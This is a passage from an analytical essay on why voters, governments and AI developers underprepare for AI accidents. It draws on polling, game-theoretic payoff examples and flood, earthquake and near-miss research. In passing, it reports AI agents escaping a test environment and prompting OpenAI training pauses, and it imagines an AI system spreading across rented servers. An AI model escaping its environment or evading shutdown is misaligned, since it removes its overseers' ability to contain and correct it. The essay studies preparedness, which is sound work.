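Many American voters are very concerned about AI, but few are interested in voting on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2%, or some 60 people in the sample, who expected extinction and did.

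Saying the other 25% "don't care" is unfair to some of them, since a person who struggles to pay the rent could reasonably rank AI third. People can also easily tell a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought much about it. Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly.

Polls that ask only about AI make it look like a stronger political issue than it is. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reported in *New Polling* (2026) that 55% of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19% were more excited. But when voters had to choose among issues at the November elections, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy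 and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). The summer's AI incidents had not changed that order. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports another survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Voters evidently can feel strongly about AI when it affects them locally, since 72% in a separate survey cited there opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

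Suppose a member of Congress with 300,000 voters wants to fund an emergency team for AI incidents. If the district resembles the poll, about 6,000 of those voters expect extinction and put AI in their top two issues. If a tenth of them hear about the member's vote, and half of those switch to supporting the member because of it, the member gains 300 votes. Closing a local clinic to pay for the team could easily lose more than that. The clinic's patients would also know the closure affected them and could complain, whereas nobody can identify the people whose lives the team saved by preventing an AI accident.

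Officials have more to gain from some kinds of preparation than from others. Gasper and Reeves (2011) examined American elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished governors and presidents for severe weather damage, but responded far more strongly to what those officials did about it. An official who expects an AI incident within a few years therefore has a selfish reason to rehearse a fast and visible response. Quietly preventing the incident would earn much less credit. This incentive is useful, but it is weakest for the worst risks, because there might be no elections after a catastrophe from which society could not recover.

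Voters may also overestimate the cost of preparing. In experiments described in *Preferences for Prevention* (2023), Andrews and Ryan found that people assume expensive problems have expensive solutions. A politician who proposes a cheap AI measure, such as naming a lead department, might first have to explain that it is cheap.

### Why one careful company is not enough

Mengesha calls the ability to withstand AI failures a public good because it also protects those who paid nothing towards it. Each AI developer therefore has a reason to let others, including its competitors, pay for it.

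Using the earlier numbers, suppose an accident at any of five developers would hurt all five equally, because the public would lose trust and governments would restrict the whole industry. Each safeguard costs the company that buys it £20 million a year and saves the industry £50 million, or £10 million per company.

| How many of the other four buy the safeguard | This company's result if it buys | This company's result if it does not |
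|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10m loss | £0 |
| 2 | £10m gain | £20m gain |
| 4 | £30m gain | £40m gain |

Each company is £10 million better off not buying, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, nobody buys and each gains nothing, although each would have gained £30 million if they had all bought. Warning all five chief executives would not change the payoffs in the table.

Competition also makes caution more expensive. Suppose the safeguard delays a new model, and £30 million of sales go to a rival in the meantime. Customers still get a model, so society has lost little beyond the £20 million spent on the safeguard, but the careful company has lost £50 million. Even if it had to bear the entire cost of an accident, the company would only break even by adding the safeguard. Making one company fully liable for its accidents would therefore not be enough to overcome the pressure of a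 race, although a rule that delayed every company equally might be.

Mengesha adds that companies benefit from keeping their commitments vague. If a policy names a test score at which the company will stop, regulators can enforce it, rivals can predict when they will have the market to themselves, and managers lose the power to decide. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" has none of these effects, so the company can still bargain later over what it means. Leading developers made pledges to pause that had the same drawbacks for them, and have since weakened those pledges.

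A company can be vague for innocent reasons. Nobody knows exactly which test result should count as dangerous, and Mengesha points out that too many false alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while a missed alarm lets harm build up unseen. Companies also have to keep paying specialists to update the tests, or the tests soon become too infrequent to warn anyone. But a company that was vague only because the science was uncertain could still say who will decide, how soon and on what evidence. If it leaves those out as well, a desire to keep its options open becomes a better explanation.

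Mengesha argues from economic theory and other industries, and does not measure what AI developers spend or what caution costs them. Uncertainty may make matters worse, since in some experiments Mengesha cites, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger began. To find out how strong these pressures are in AI, researchers would need companies' own estimates of what a month's delay costs, and companies have little reason to publish them.

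### What an accident would cost the company

But accidents are bad for the company responsible, because victims can sue, customers can leave and regulators can restrict or fine it. A developer worth £200 billion would lose £4 billion if a £10 billion accident reduced its value by just 2%. That loss is 40% of the damage, the share at which the safeguard in the first example starts to pay for itself. Investors might well react more strongly, so a large developer probably has good selfish reasons to prevent accidents of this size.

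This reply also fits some of the evidence on company behavior. Most organizations in McKinsey's survey were already tackling inaccurate AI output, which annoys paying customers straight away. OpenAI's pauses in training after its agents escaped suggest that a frightening incident can lead a company to accept a delay, whether from fear of lawsuits or simple alarm.

But the reply gets weaker as the accident gets bigger. If every figure in the first example were 100 times larger, the accident would cause £1 trillion of damage and the safeguard would cost £2 billion a year. The safeguard would save society an average of £5 billion a year. The developer, worth £200 billion, could lose at most 20% of the £1 trillion, so it would save at most £1 billion a year and would not buy the safeguard. Stricter liability law would not help, because a court cannot collect more than the company owns.

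Each of the three penalties also has gaps. If someone planned a biological attack with the help of several AI models, victims would struggle to prove which developer was to blame. Customers judge the product they use and cannot see how well a company guards an unreleased model. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a company with £20 billion of sales would pay at most £600 million, which is 6% of a £10 billion loss. New restrictions after an accident could cost the industry far more, but they would fall on careful and careless companies alike, which does give careful companies a reason to support rules that bind the careless ones.

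### Telling weak incentives from inattention

If the incentive explanation is right, better information will usually change little by itself. Suppose the company that bears 20% of the damage believes the yearly chance of an accident is 0.5%, and new research convinces it that the true figure is 1%. The safeguard's value to the company rises from £5 million a year to £10 million, but the safeguard still costs £20 million. If a company bore all the damage but had never looked into the risk, one good memo would be enough to persuade it to buy the safeguard.

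A large enough change in belief can overcome a weak incentive. At a yearly chance of 2%, the company that bears 20% of the damage breaks even. At 4%, roughly the yearly chance of losing control of AI implied by the survey of national security practitioners, the safeguard would save the company £40 million a year, so it should pay without any new law. Many such events would probably do far less than £10 billion of damage, so this comparison overstates the company's incentive to pay, but it is still worth arguing about likelihood, even with people who act only in their own interest.

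Information can also change the incentive itself. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mullin and Hansen told some local elected officials, chosen at random, that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase. The coverage may have changed their incentives by convincing them that voters would notice if they did nothing, or it may just have made the problem harder to forget.

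To test whether ignorance is what keeps officials from preparing for an AI risk, researchers could give them all the same briefing and tell a randomly chosen half that their decisions would be published. If that half funded more preparation, the others must have held back for some reason other than ignorance.

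## What studies of floods and earthquakes show about knowing and preparing

Families in flood plains and earthquake zones have to decide whether to spend money now to prepare for a disaster that may never reach them. Researchers have asked tens of thousands of such people how much danger they see and what they have done about it, so there is far more evidence about floods and earthquakes than about AI. But most of this research concerns households, and many of the studies share a statistical flaw that can make awareness look useless when it is not.

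People can know about a danger and still not take even very easy steps. In a public lecture at Kyoto University, Fujimi (2022) described a 2018 survey of 2,055 people about hazard maps, which mark the areas a disaster is likely to hit. Of those who answered, 91% wanted to see the map and 55% had never looked at one. At least 46% therefore wanted to look but never had, although it would have taken almost no effort.

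### The risk perception paradox

*The Risk Perception Paradox* (Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, 2013) reviewed case studies of floods, droughts, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, wildfires and landslides. People's view of a risk depended mostly on whether they had lived through the hazard and whether they trusted the authorities and experts. Age, education, income and media coverage mattered less, and mainly strengthened or weakened the effects of experience and trust.

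The review also examined the common assumption that people who see a high risk will prepare for it. Wachinger and colleagues found that this is not necessarily true, and that some people who see a high risk still choose not to prepare. They called this the risk perception paradox and offered three explanations, which Stolero, Elkady and colleagues (2024), in *Do first responders and populations perceive risks similarly?*, summarize as follows:

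1. People accept the risk because they value what comes with it, such as a home beside a river.
2. They do not feel able to act, and often leave the job to somebody else.
3. They lack the money or the personal resources to change much.

The first explanation, that people accept the risk, can describe a sensible choice. Suppose a family saves £3,000 a year in rent by living beside a river and expects flood damage to average £1,000 a year. The family is right to stay, but the low rent does not explain why it has not bought a £200 barrier that would prevent half the damage. Accepting a risk is a better explanation of where people live than of why they neglect cheap precautions.

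The second explanation is that people's preparation depends on who they think is responsible for it. Wachinger and Renn (2010), in *Risk perception and natural hazards*, used a case study of the river Elbe to argue that this belief affects both how people see a flood risk and how they manage it. Shreve, Fordham and colleagues (2014), in *Report on risk perception and preparedness*, an EU-funded review, found that citizens often preferred flood defences paid for by the state and that many did not know their own legal duties. Such people may already know how severe a flood could be but still need to be told who is responsible for protecting against it.

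Foreign residents of Tokyo illustrate the third. *Risk Awareness and Impediments to Disaster Preparedness of Foreign Residents* found that about 67% of them thought a severe hazard or disaster was likely and nearly 58% expected it to be serious, but their capacity to carry out the recommended measures was low. More information about earthquake risk would probably do little to help them prepare.

### Threat and coping

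Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983, is a more general account of why fear may not lead to action. In this theory, people make two judgments. Threat appraisal is their view of how likely the event is and how badly it would hurt them. Coping appraisal is their view of whether a protective measure works, whether they can carry it out and how much money, time or effort it would take. Someone who sees a serious threat and no way of coping may deny the danger, hope for the best or decide that nothing can be done.

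Suppose two neighbours both expect a flood within ten years and are equally afraid of it. One has seen a flood barrier keep water out of a nearby house and knows that it took ten minutes to fit. The other has heard that barriers leak. The first neighbour is more likely to buy a barrier. In *Insights into flood-coping appraisals of Protection Motivation Theory*, Bubeck, Botzen and colleagues (2018) studied residents of Germany and France and found that people who learned from friends and neighbours felt better able to cope. Income, education and similar characteristics were not enough to explain who felt able to cope.

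Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's protective action decision model, which they set out in 1992 and revised in 2012, follows a person through a series of questions:

1. Is there a real threat?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which option is best?
5. Do I have to do it now?

A person can stop at any of these questions. The last one may prevent the most preparation for rare events, because if a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, the correct answer on almost any day is no. Lindell and Perry also consider how far people see the others involved as expert, trustworthy and responsible for protection. Their model therefore covers the second explanation for the paradox better than Rogers's theory does.

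Bamberg, Masson and colleagues (2017) combined 35 studies of flood prevention, covering 35,419 people, to see how well the two appraisals predict what people do. Threat appraisal had a correlation of 0.23 with preventing flood damage or intending to, and coping appraisal had a correlation of 0.30. (Anyone who relies on the exact figures should check them against the corrigendum of 2020.)

If half of 200 households prepare, a correlation of 0.30 between feeling able to cope and preparing would mean that about 65 of the 100 households that feel most able to cope prepare, compared with 35 of the 100 that feel least able. For feeling threatened, a correlation of 0.23 would mean about 62 of the most threatened 100 and 38 of the least. Both appraisals help to predict preparation, and the difference between them is small. Threat appraisal alone accounts for about 5% of the variation between people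 and coping appraisal alone for 9%, so most of the variation has other causes.

Some studies find much stronger links. In *Earthquake preparedness in female students*, risk perception explained 23.8 percentage points more of the variation in preparedness than psychological resilience did alone. But its measure of risk perception included beliefs about institutions and the community, and the students' views of their own exposure made no separate contribution. *Resilience and Preparedness Across Place* reports that people who felt at risk from national threats had taken more steps to prepare, but the link was much weaker for local risks. Shreve and colleagues note that researchers have never agreed on a definition of risk perception, so some of the disagreement about whether it matters may come from measuring different things.

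### When preparing makes people feel safer

In most of these surveys, each person answers only once. This is a serious problem because fear may lead people to prepare, and preparing may then make them less afraid. A survey taken afterwards will include some well-prepared people who see little risk, and fear may seem to have played no part in their preparation.

Suppose 100 households think their flood risk is high and 100 others think it is low. Over the next year, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second prepare for a flood. Worry has raised the preparation rate by 20 percentage points. But 20 of the 60 worried households that prepared now feel safe and tell a researcher their risk is low.

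| | Risk seen as high | Risk seen as low |
|---|---|---|
| Households before anyone prepares | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, households that go on to prepare | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Households at the time of the survey | 80 | 120 |
| Of these, households that have prepared | 40 (50%) | 60 (50%) |

The researcher finds that half of each group has prepared and concludes that risk perception makes no difference. If 30 households had felt reassured instead of 20, the researcher would find that 43% of worried households and 54% of unworried ones had prepared, and might conclude that worry discourages preparation.

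The reassurance can be rational. *Financial Preparation, Disaster Experience, and Disaster Risk Perception of Rural Households*, a study of earthquake areas in China's Sichuan province, suggests that families with savings, insurance and several sources of income expect an earthquake to do them less harm because they could recover from it; they may well be right.

Kazuya Nakayachi, a social psychologist at Doshisha University in Japan, looked for both effects in survey data. *An analysis of the risk perception paradox and its application*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, reports that higher risk perception predicted more preparation, while more preparation predicted lower risk perception. Nakayachi concluded that the two effects cancel out, so the paradox may only be apparent.

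Nakayachi used structural equation modelling, a method that fits several equations to the data at once. A simple version has two:

- preparation = a × perceived risk + other causes
- perceived risk = b × preparation + other causes

If the other causes of perceived risk and the other causes of preparation are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between perceived risk and preparation is (a + b) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²)). With a = 0.3 and b = −0.2, the correlation is only about 0.09. With b = −0.3 it is zero, even though fear still has the same effect on preparation.

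One survey provides a single correlation, and many pairs of values for a and b would fit it. To choose between them, the researcher needs something that directly affects only one side. For example, a landlord might fit flood doors without asking the tenants, which changes how prepared they are whatever they believed beforehand. The resulting estimate is reliable only if the landlord's decision had nothing to do with the tenants' fears. The KAKEN entry gives the direction of Nakayachi's two paths but not their size, so it shows that the paradox could be an illusion but not how much of it is.

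A panel study, which questions the same people more than once, can better separate the two effects. In the example, it would record who was worried before anyone prepared, and so correctly compare 60% with 40%. Noel Brewer, Neil Weinstein and colleagues did this in a 2004 study of adults deciding whether to be vaccinated against Lyme disease. They found both effects, in the expected order. People who at first saw a higher risk were more likely to get the vaccine, and those who got it then saw less risk than before. But a vaccination takes a few minutes, and people worried enough to get one might still never take on a job as large as rebuilding a basement.

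Panel studies can also give biased results. Many people in a flood plain have already taken some precautions by the first interview, and those precautions may have made them less worried. Dropouts can also distort the results. Suppose 20 of the 40 worried households that did nothing were too embarrassed to answer again. The researcher would find that 60 of the remaining 80 worried households had prepared, and the effect of worry would look like 35 percentage points instead of 20.

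The same flaw may exaggerate the importance of coping appraisal. Fitting a flood barrier can raise people's confidence, because they learn that it is easy, and can also lower their fear. A survey taken only once would then make confidence look like a stronger cause of preparation than it is, and fear look like a weaker one. This could explain all of the small difference that Bamberg and colleagues found between the two.

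### A Greek flood survey and the effect of trust

Papagiannaki, Kotroni and colleagues used a different design in *How awareness and confidence affect flood-risk precautionary behavior of Greek citizens* (2019), separating what people had done from what they intended to do. In October 2016 they posted a 41-question survey on a popular Greek weather site and received 1,855 valid responses in five days. They gave three points for altering a home to prepare for floods or buying insurance, two for clearing drains or keeping equipment such as pumps and sandbags, and one for learning about precautions or explaining them to family. The average score was 3.9 out of 12.

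The table shows how some of the other answers correlated with these scores and with people's intention to invest in protection.

| | Measures already taken | Intention to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Worry about floods | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Confidence in own knowledge | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Severity of most recent flood | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Owning the home | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Trust in the authorities | −0.12 | Not significant |

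Perceived risk was almost unrelated to what people had already done, but more clearly related to what they intended to do. This would be expected if preparing makes people feel safer, since measures they have only planned cannot yet have reduced their sense of risk. Intentions are also easier to form than to carry out. In exploratory analyses in *From believing in climate change to adapting to climate change*, van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg found that perceiving a risk and feeling able to deal with it were associated with stronger intentions to adapt, but not with actual behaviour.

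Reassurance alone does not explain all the Greek results, because people who had taken more measures were slightly more worried than others and more willing to invest again. Papagiannaki and colleagues assumed in their model that perception and worry lead to preparation, and did not include any effect of preparation on perception or worry. Their study therefore cannot confirm or rule out what Nakayachi found.

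Confidence predicted past action better than perceived risk did, as protection motivation theory suggests. But the survey counted looking up flood precautions as a measure taken, and anyone who had done so would naturally feel better informed. The respondents were also visitors to a weather site who chose to take part, and 68% were men.

People who trusted the authorities saw less risk, worried less and had taken fewer measures. According to Papagiannaki and colleagues, trust reduces preparation partly by making people worry less. One answer on the questionnaire was that private measures were unnecessary because the state had already protected the area. A household that chose this answer may be complacent, or it may live behind a good flood wall. Someone would have to inspect the wall to know whether the household's trust was mistaken.

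Trust does not always reduce preparation. Shreve and colleagues found some studies in which people who trusted local authorities prepared more, perhaps because they were more willing to take official advice. In the experiment reported in *The Influences of Information about Societal Measure for Disaster*, Nakayachi told some participants about Japan's newer earthquake standard for buildings. Compared with people who had not received this information, those who understood it saw a higher earthquake risk and were more willing to prepare. The information seems to have reminded them of the danger, but those who understood it may also have been more careful people to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect. In a separate field experiment, Nakayachi found that giving people some emergency supplies did not make them less willing to prepare further.

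The effect of trust may therefore depend on what the trusted authority says. Residents who are told that a strengthened flood wall makes them safe have a reason to do nothing, but if they are told that the wall will not stop the largest floods, they have a reason to buy a pump.

### From households to ministries and companies

In a household, the people who notice a risk usually also pay for the protection and suffer the damage. In a ministry, a specialist notices the risk, a minister decides whether it matters, a finance official controls the money and the public suffers the damage, so asking whether "the ministry" sees a high risk may not mean much. Shreve and colleagues point out that most flood studies cover individuals and households, and that hardly anyone discusses business continuity plans, the arrangements a company makes to keep working through a disruption.

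Officials may also judge dangers differently from the people they protect. Stolero and colleagues compared members of the public with first responders and emergency officials in seven countries early in 2021. The professionals rated extreme weather and natural hazards higher than the public did in six countries, and the public rated pandemics and failures of services such as water and energy higher in six. The sizes of these differences are doubtful, because the professionals rated their awareness from 1 to 5 while the public placed coloured discs on a screen to show how close each danger felt. Sweden's sample also had only 17 professionals. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that officials differ from householders only in their resources.

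In 1997 James Dahlhamer and Melvin D'Souza published a study of businesses in the Memphis and Des Moines metropolitan areas and found that larger businesses had prepared more for disasters. This fits the idea that smaller ones lack the means, but larger businesses also have more to lose and are more likely to employ someone whose job is to write the plan.

*Local government Disaster Risk Communication*, by Yamada, Kubota and colleagues, reports a survey sent to the disaster departments of every Japanese prefecture and city in the winter of 2021–22. Replies came from 29 of the 47 prefectures and 460 of the 792 cities. In their model of the cities, suffering a disaster led to dealing with disaster risk, which led to communicating the risk to residents. Experience may influence city governments much as it influences households. But officials rated their own departments at a single point in time,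 and cities that suffer disasters are often in dangerous places, where officials may already have taken the risk seriously before any disaster.

The statistical problem applies to organizations facing AI risk as much as to households. If a survey found that the AI companies most worried about losing control of their systems were no better prepared than the others, that wouldn't show that worry is useless, because preparing might have made some of the others calmer. Preparing could also make a company more worried. A family that buys a pump usually feels safer, but a company that tests whether its staff can shut down an AI agent may discover that they can't. Nobody knows which effect is larger in organizations.

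Coping appraisal probably matters to organizations too. In McKinsey's survey, organizations named gaps in knowledge and training far more often than a lack of executive support, so many managers may want to act but not know how. A householder can see a flood barrier hold back water, but no government has shown that it could contain an AI system spreading across rented servers. Telling officials they can cope is useful only if it is true, so advocates of preparedness would first have to test the measures they recommend.

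The tendency to leave the job to others may be stronger in organizations than in households. AI developers and governments, for example, may each wait for the other to act. A family can ask the council whether it will protect them, but a ministry that wrongly expects another department to handle an AI emergency may not find out until one happens.

The findings about trust apply to AI only by analogy. A hospital that trusts its AI supplier's safeguards may not rehearse working without the system, much as some Greek households relied on the state. This is plausible, but the flood studies did not measure it. Hospitals also have regulators and lawyers who can require a backup even if managers trust the supplier.

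AI developers differ from a family that accepts the risk of floods for cheap rent beside a river. The family gets both the benefit and the damage, so it has good reason to weigh one against the other. If a developer has a serious accident, other people would suffer much of the damage. Lack of means is also a poor excuse for the largest developers, which can spend billions of dollars on computing, but it could be a real obstacle for a small company or a local council that uses AI and has nobody to write a plan.

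## Experiments on near misses, rare losses and uncertain thresholds

Researchers struggle to separate cause from effect in surveys of people who live with floods, but they can do so in experiments by randomly assigning people to receive different information. Psychologists and economists have used such experiments to study how people react to near misses, very unlikely losses, and dangers that begin at an unknown threshold.

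### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss warns an organization of danger while doing little harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) suspected that managers often waste the warning because they count the near miss as a success.

In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space project whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. They rated managers who had narrowly escaped failure about as highly as managers who had succeeded, and rated both differently from managers who had failed. Since chance decides whether a near miss becomes a failure, the participants were partly rating luck. If 100 managers skip a safety check and each runs a 10% risk of disaster, on average 90 will avoid disaster and keep their good reputations, and some of them will go on to run larger projects.

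Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, participants managed the daily operations of a simulated mission and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If officials react the same way, a risk register may not reveal the change, because it records their probability estimates but not how worried they are.

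Feeling a little safer after a success can be rational. Suppose an engineer thinks a spacecraft's design is equally likely to be sound, with a 10% chance of failing on each mission, or poor, with a 40% chance. The engineer's estimate of the chance of failure on the first mission is the average, 25%. If that mission succeeds, the design is more likely to be sound, and the estimate for the next mission should fall to 22%.

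Now suppose the craft returns with a part that almost broke. If this happens on 30% of missions with poor designs and 5% of missions with sound ones, the estimated probability that the design is poor should rise to about 36%. An engineer who records only that the mission succeeded will lower the estimate instead of raising it.

### Escapes and almost-disasters

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger afterwards and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged people to protect themselves.

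Dillon-Merrill, in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". If a row of trees happens to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe. Evidence of harm, such as a crushed car on the other side of the trees, makes that conclusion harder to reach. Dillon-Merrill thinks that near misses mainly change how dangerous an event feels, not how likely people think it is. This view fits the results of the space experiments.

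The same researchers found similar effects with storms. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that information about earlier near misses made people less likely to buy flood insurance. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people told about a past near miss that had done no damage were less likely to protect themselves from a new hurricane than people told nothing about the past or told about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

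This last experiment suggests that a frightening account of a near miss may only cancel the false comfort of an account that makes it seem harmless, leaving people about as careful as if they had heard neither. That would still be useful to an organization whose staff already know about the near miss.

Dillon and Tinsley worked on all of these studies, so evidence from other researchers is especially valuable. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, ran four studies based on a different explanation. Kirshner argues that people who have just had a near miss focus too much on the details of that case and too little on how often such cases end badly. If this is right, an organization might do better to show its managers the long-run failure rate than to retell the latest near miss.

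Evidence from real hurricanes is more mixed. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions whether to leave, according to research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that Dillon-Merrill describes. In Florida, researchers surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas while Hurricane Dorian threatened them, and 255 of the same households again after it had missed. They were less worried by then, but people ought to worry less once a storm has gone, so this does not show that the near miss made them complacent.

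A report on an AI agent that escapes from a test environment, as happened in July 2026, could stress that nobody was hurt or list the systems the agent could have reached. Both versions could be true, but the experiments suggest that readers of the second would be more careful afterwards.

### Insurance against a rare loss

Many people seem to ignore a risk altogether if its probability is low enough. Researchers call the probability at which people start to pay attention a "threshold level of concern". In a study of 1,041 Dutch homeowners, this threshold for buying flood insurance was lower among people who worried about floods or expected to regret being uninsured. When Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in 2017, only 17% of the worst-affected residents had flood insurance, according to an official estimate.

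The Texans may have had other reasons, such as the price or the hope of government aid. An experiment can rule out some of these reasons by telling people the exact odds and offering insurance at an "actuarially fair" price, which equals the average loss. If a flood has a 1% chance of causing $45,000 of damage, the fair price is $450. Anyone who dislikes risk should buy at that price, and buy again the next year if the odds have not changed.

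In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) told participants how likely a hurricane was and how much they would lose, and said that neither would change from one period to the next. 63% of participants behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of how a rational person weighs outcomes by their probability. Wharton's *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which 31% of participants switched between being insured and uninsured at least once in ten periods. Some apparently dropped their insurance because a year had passed without a hurricane, or bought it because one had struck, although neither event affected the odds.

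People therefore don't always treat small probabilities as zero. In another experiment, with a 1% yearly chance of a flood, about 62% of participants bought insurance priced at the average loss. Nearly tripling the price reduced that share by only about ten percentage points. Some of those who refused even the lower price were probably treating 1% as zero, though others may have enjoyed the gamble.

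A committee with the same mix of opinions could have trouble agreeing on what to spend. The average of its members' opinions might look sensible even though hardly any of them held that view.

### Stating the risk over 30 years

People who ignore a 1% yearly chance may respond to the same risk when it is stated over a longer period. If the chance is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 1% yearly chance over 30 years, this is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

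Researchers tested this way of stating risk in six online experiments with nearly 10,000 participants. In the first five, people chose repeatedly between a small certain cost, such as an insurance premium, and a 1% chance of a much larger loss. Some saw the chance of a loss over one year (or one round), and others saw it over 30. The table shows how many more people chose protection in the first round when they saw the 30-year figure.

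| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A gamble, with no mention of floods | 1,076 | 11.7 |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 15.2 |
| Flood insurance, with gains and losses carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 12.5 |
| Flood insurance, with participants from flood-prone American counties | 1,019 | 5.7 |
| Flood insurance, with carry-over and several other periods tested | 1,081 | 17.3 |

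These effects are large for a change that costs nothing. They lasted for most of the 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each round whether a loss had occurred. The effect was smallest among people from flood-prone areas, perhaps because 72% of them bought insurance when they saw the one-year figure, which left fewer people to persuade. In that group, the effect disappeared temporarily after a flood, when some insured participants dropped their policies, possibly because they thought another flood so soon was unlikely.

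People seem to have considered the length of the period as well as the probability. A 5% chance over five years increased purchases by 14.1 percentage points, and an 87% chance over 200 years increased them only slightly more, by 16.8. In the sixth experiment, the researchers varied the chance and the period separately. People were more likely to buy when the chance was higher, but raising it from 1% to 63% had only half as much effect when the period was 200 years instead of ten.

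One objection is that the 30-year figure merely frightens people into buying insurance they do not want. To test this, the researchers showed some participants from flood-prone areas both figures. On average, their purchase rate was 3 percentage points higher than that of participants who saw only the one-year figure, and 2.2 points lower than that of participants who saw only the 30-year figure. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it only suggests that the 30-year figure partly informs people and partly pushes them to buy.

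Officials could state AI risks in this way, but it would change the order of risks on a register only if some of them were growing. Constant risks rank the same over 30 years as over one. Suppose one risk stays at 1% a year and another starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points each year. Over five years the constant risk is more likely to occur (4.9% against 3.0%), but over ten years the growing one is (10.5% against 9.6%). If the danger from AI is growing, the five-year period that Britain uses for most risks will understate its importance compared with a steadier hazard such as flooding.

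The calculation is less reliable for AI than for floods, because nobody knows the yearly chance of a disaster or how it will change. The framing also doesn't show that a safeguard is worth buying, because over 30 years the total cost of protection rises along with the chance of a disaster.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

In these insurance experiments, each person chooses alone. AI developers and governments also have to consider what others will do and whether their combined efforts will be enough. Economists study such problems with threshold games, in which a group avoids a catastrophe only if its members' contributions reach a certain total.

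Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used these games to study climate negotiations. Players cooperated when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where it was. According to Mengesha, this happens even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

A simplified game with invented numbers shows why. Ten players each have £20 and may pay up to £10 into a fund. They do not get this money back. If the fund reaches the threshold, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, each player loses £15.

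Suppose everyone knows the threshold is £50. If the other nine players each pay £5, the tenth should also pay £5, because doing so avoids a £15 loss. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from £0 to £100, with every amount equally likely. Each extra pound then reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth only 15p to the person who pays it, so a selfish player would pay nothing.

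| Game | What each player pays | What each ends with | Could one player gain by paying a different amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold of £50 | £5 | £15 | No |
| Known threshold of £50 | Nothing | £5 | No |
| Unknown threshold, £0 to £100 | £10 | £10 | Yes, by paying nothing |
| Unknown threshold, £0 to £100 | Nothing | £5 | No |

With the unknown threshold, each of the ten players would be £5 better off if everyone paid the full amount, but each has a reason to pay less. Players could still cooperate without knowing the threshold exactly if the range of possible thresholds, centred on £50, were less than £15 wide. Each pound paid within that range would then be worth more than £1 to the player who paid it.

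Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have the same effect in this game. If the threshold is £50 and the loss is equally likely to be £5 or £25, the average loss is still £15, so a player who cares about the average has good reason to pay. Mengesha groups uncertainty about the consequences with uncertainty about the threshold, but in this simple case only uncertainty about the threshold destroys cooperation.

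AI developers' situation is closer to the game with the wide range, because nobody knows which level of capability would make a system dangerous. A month's delay might prevent a disaster, or it might make no difference because the danger is still far away. The danger may instead grow steadily with capability, without a sharp threshold, but each company would still have a reason to leave caution to others.

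Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and governments would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. In the game, such a registry would help players who know the threshold, because they hold back mainly for fear that others will not pay. It would do little for players facing the wide range of possible thresholds, who lose 85p on every pound they pay, whatever the others do. Mengesha also proposes a bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act as promised. This would help these players more, because any penalty above 85p for each unpaid pound would make it worthwhile to pay.

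Better tests of dangerous capabilities could also help, if they narrowed the range enough. A government that counted the benefits to all ten players would not have to wait for such tests, because every £1 it spent would save the group £1.50.

The game is still much simpler than AI development. Its players agree on the possible thresholds, have equal resources and gain nothing from getting ahead of one another. Some AI developers doubt that a catastrophe is possible, and the first to build a more capable system may win most of the market. Both differences would probably make cooperation harder, but AI companies can negotiate for years, and governments can impose rules on them.

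### Messages about AI

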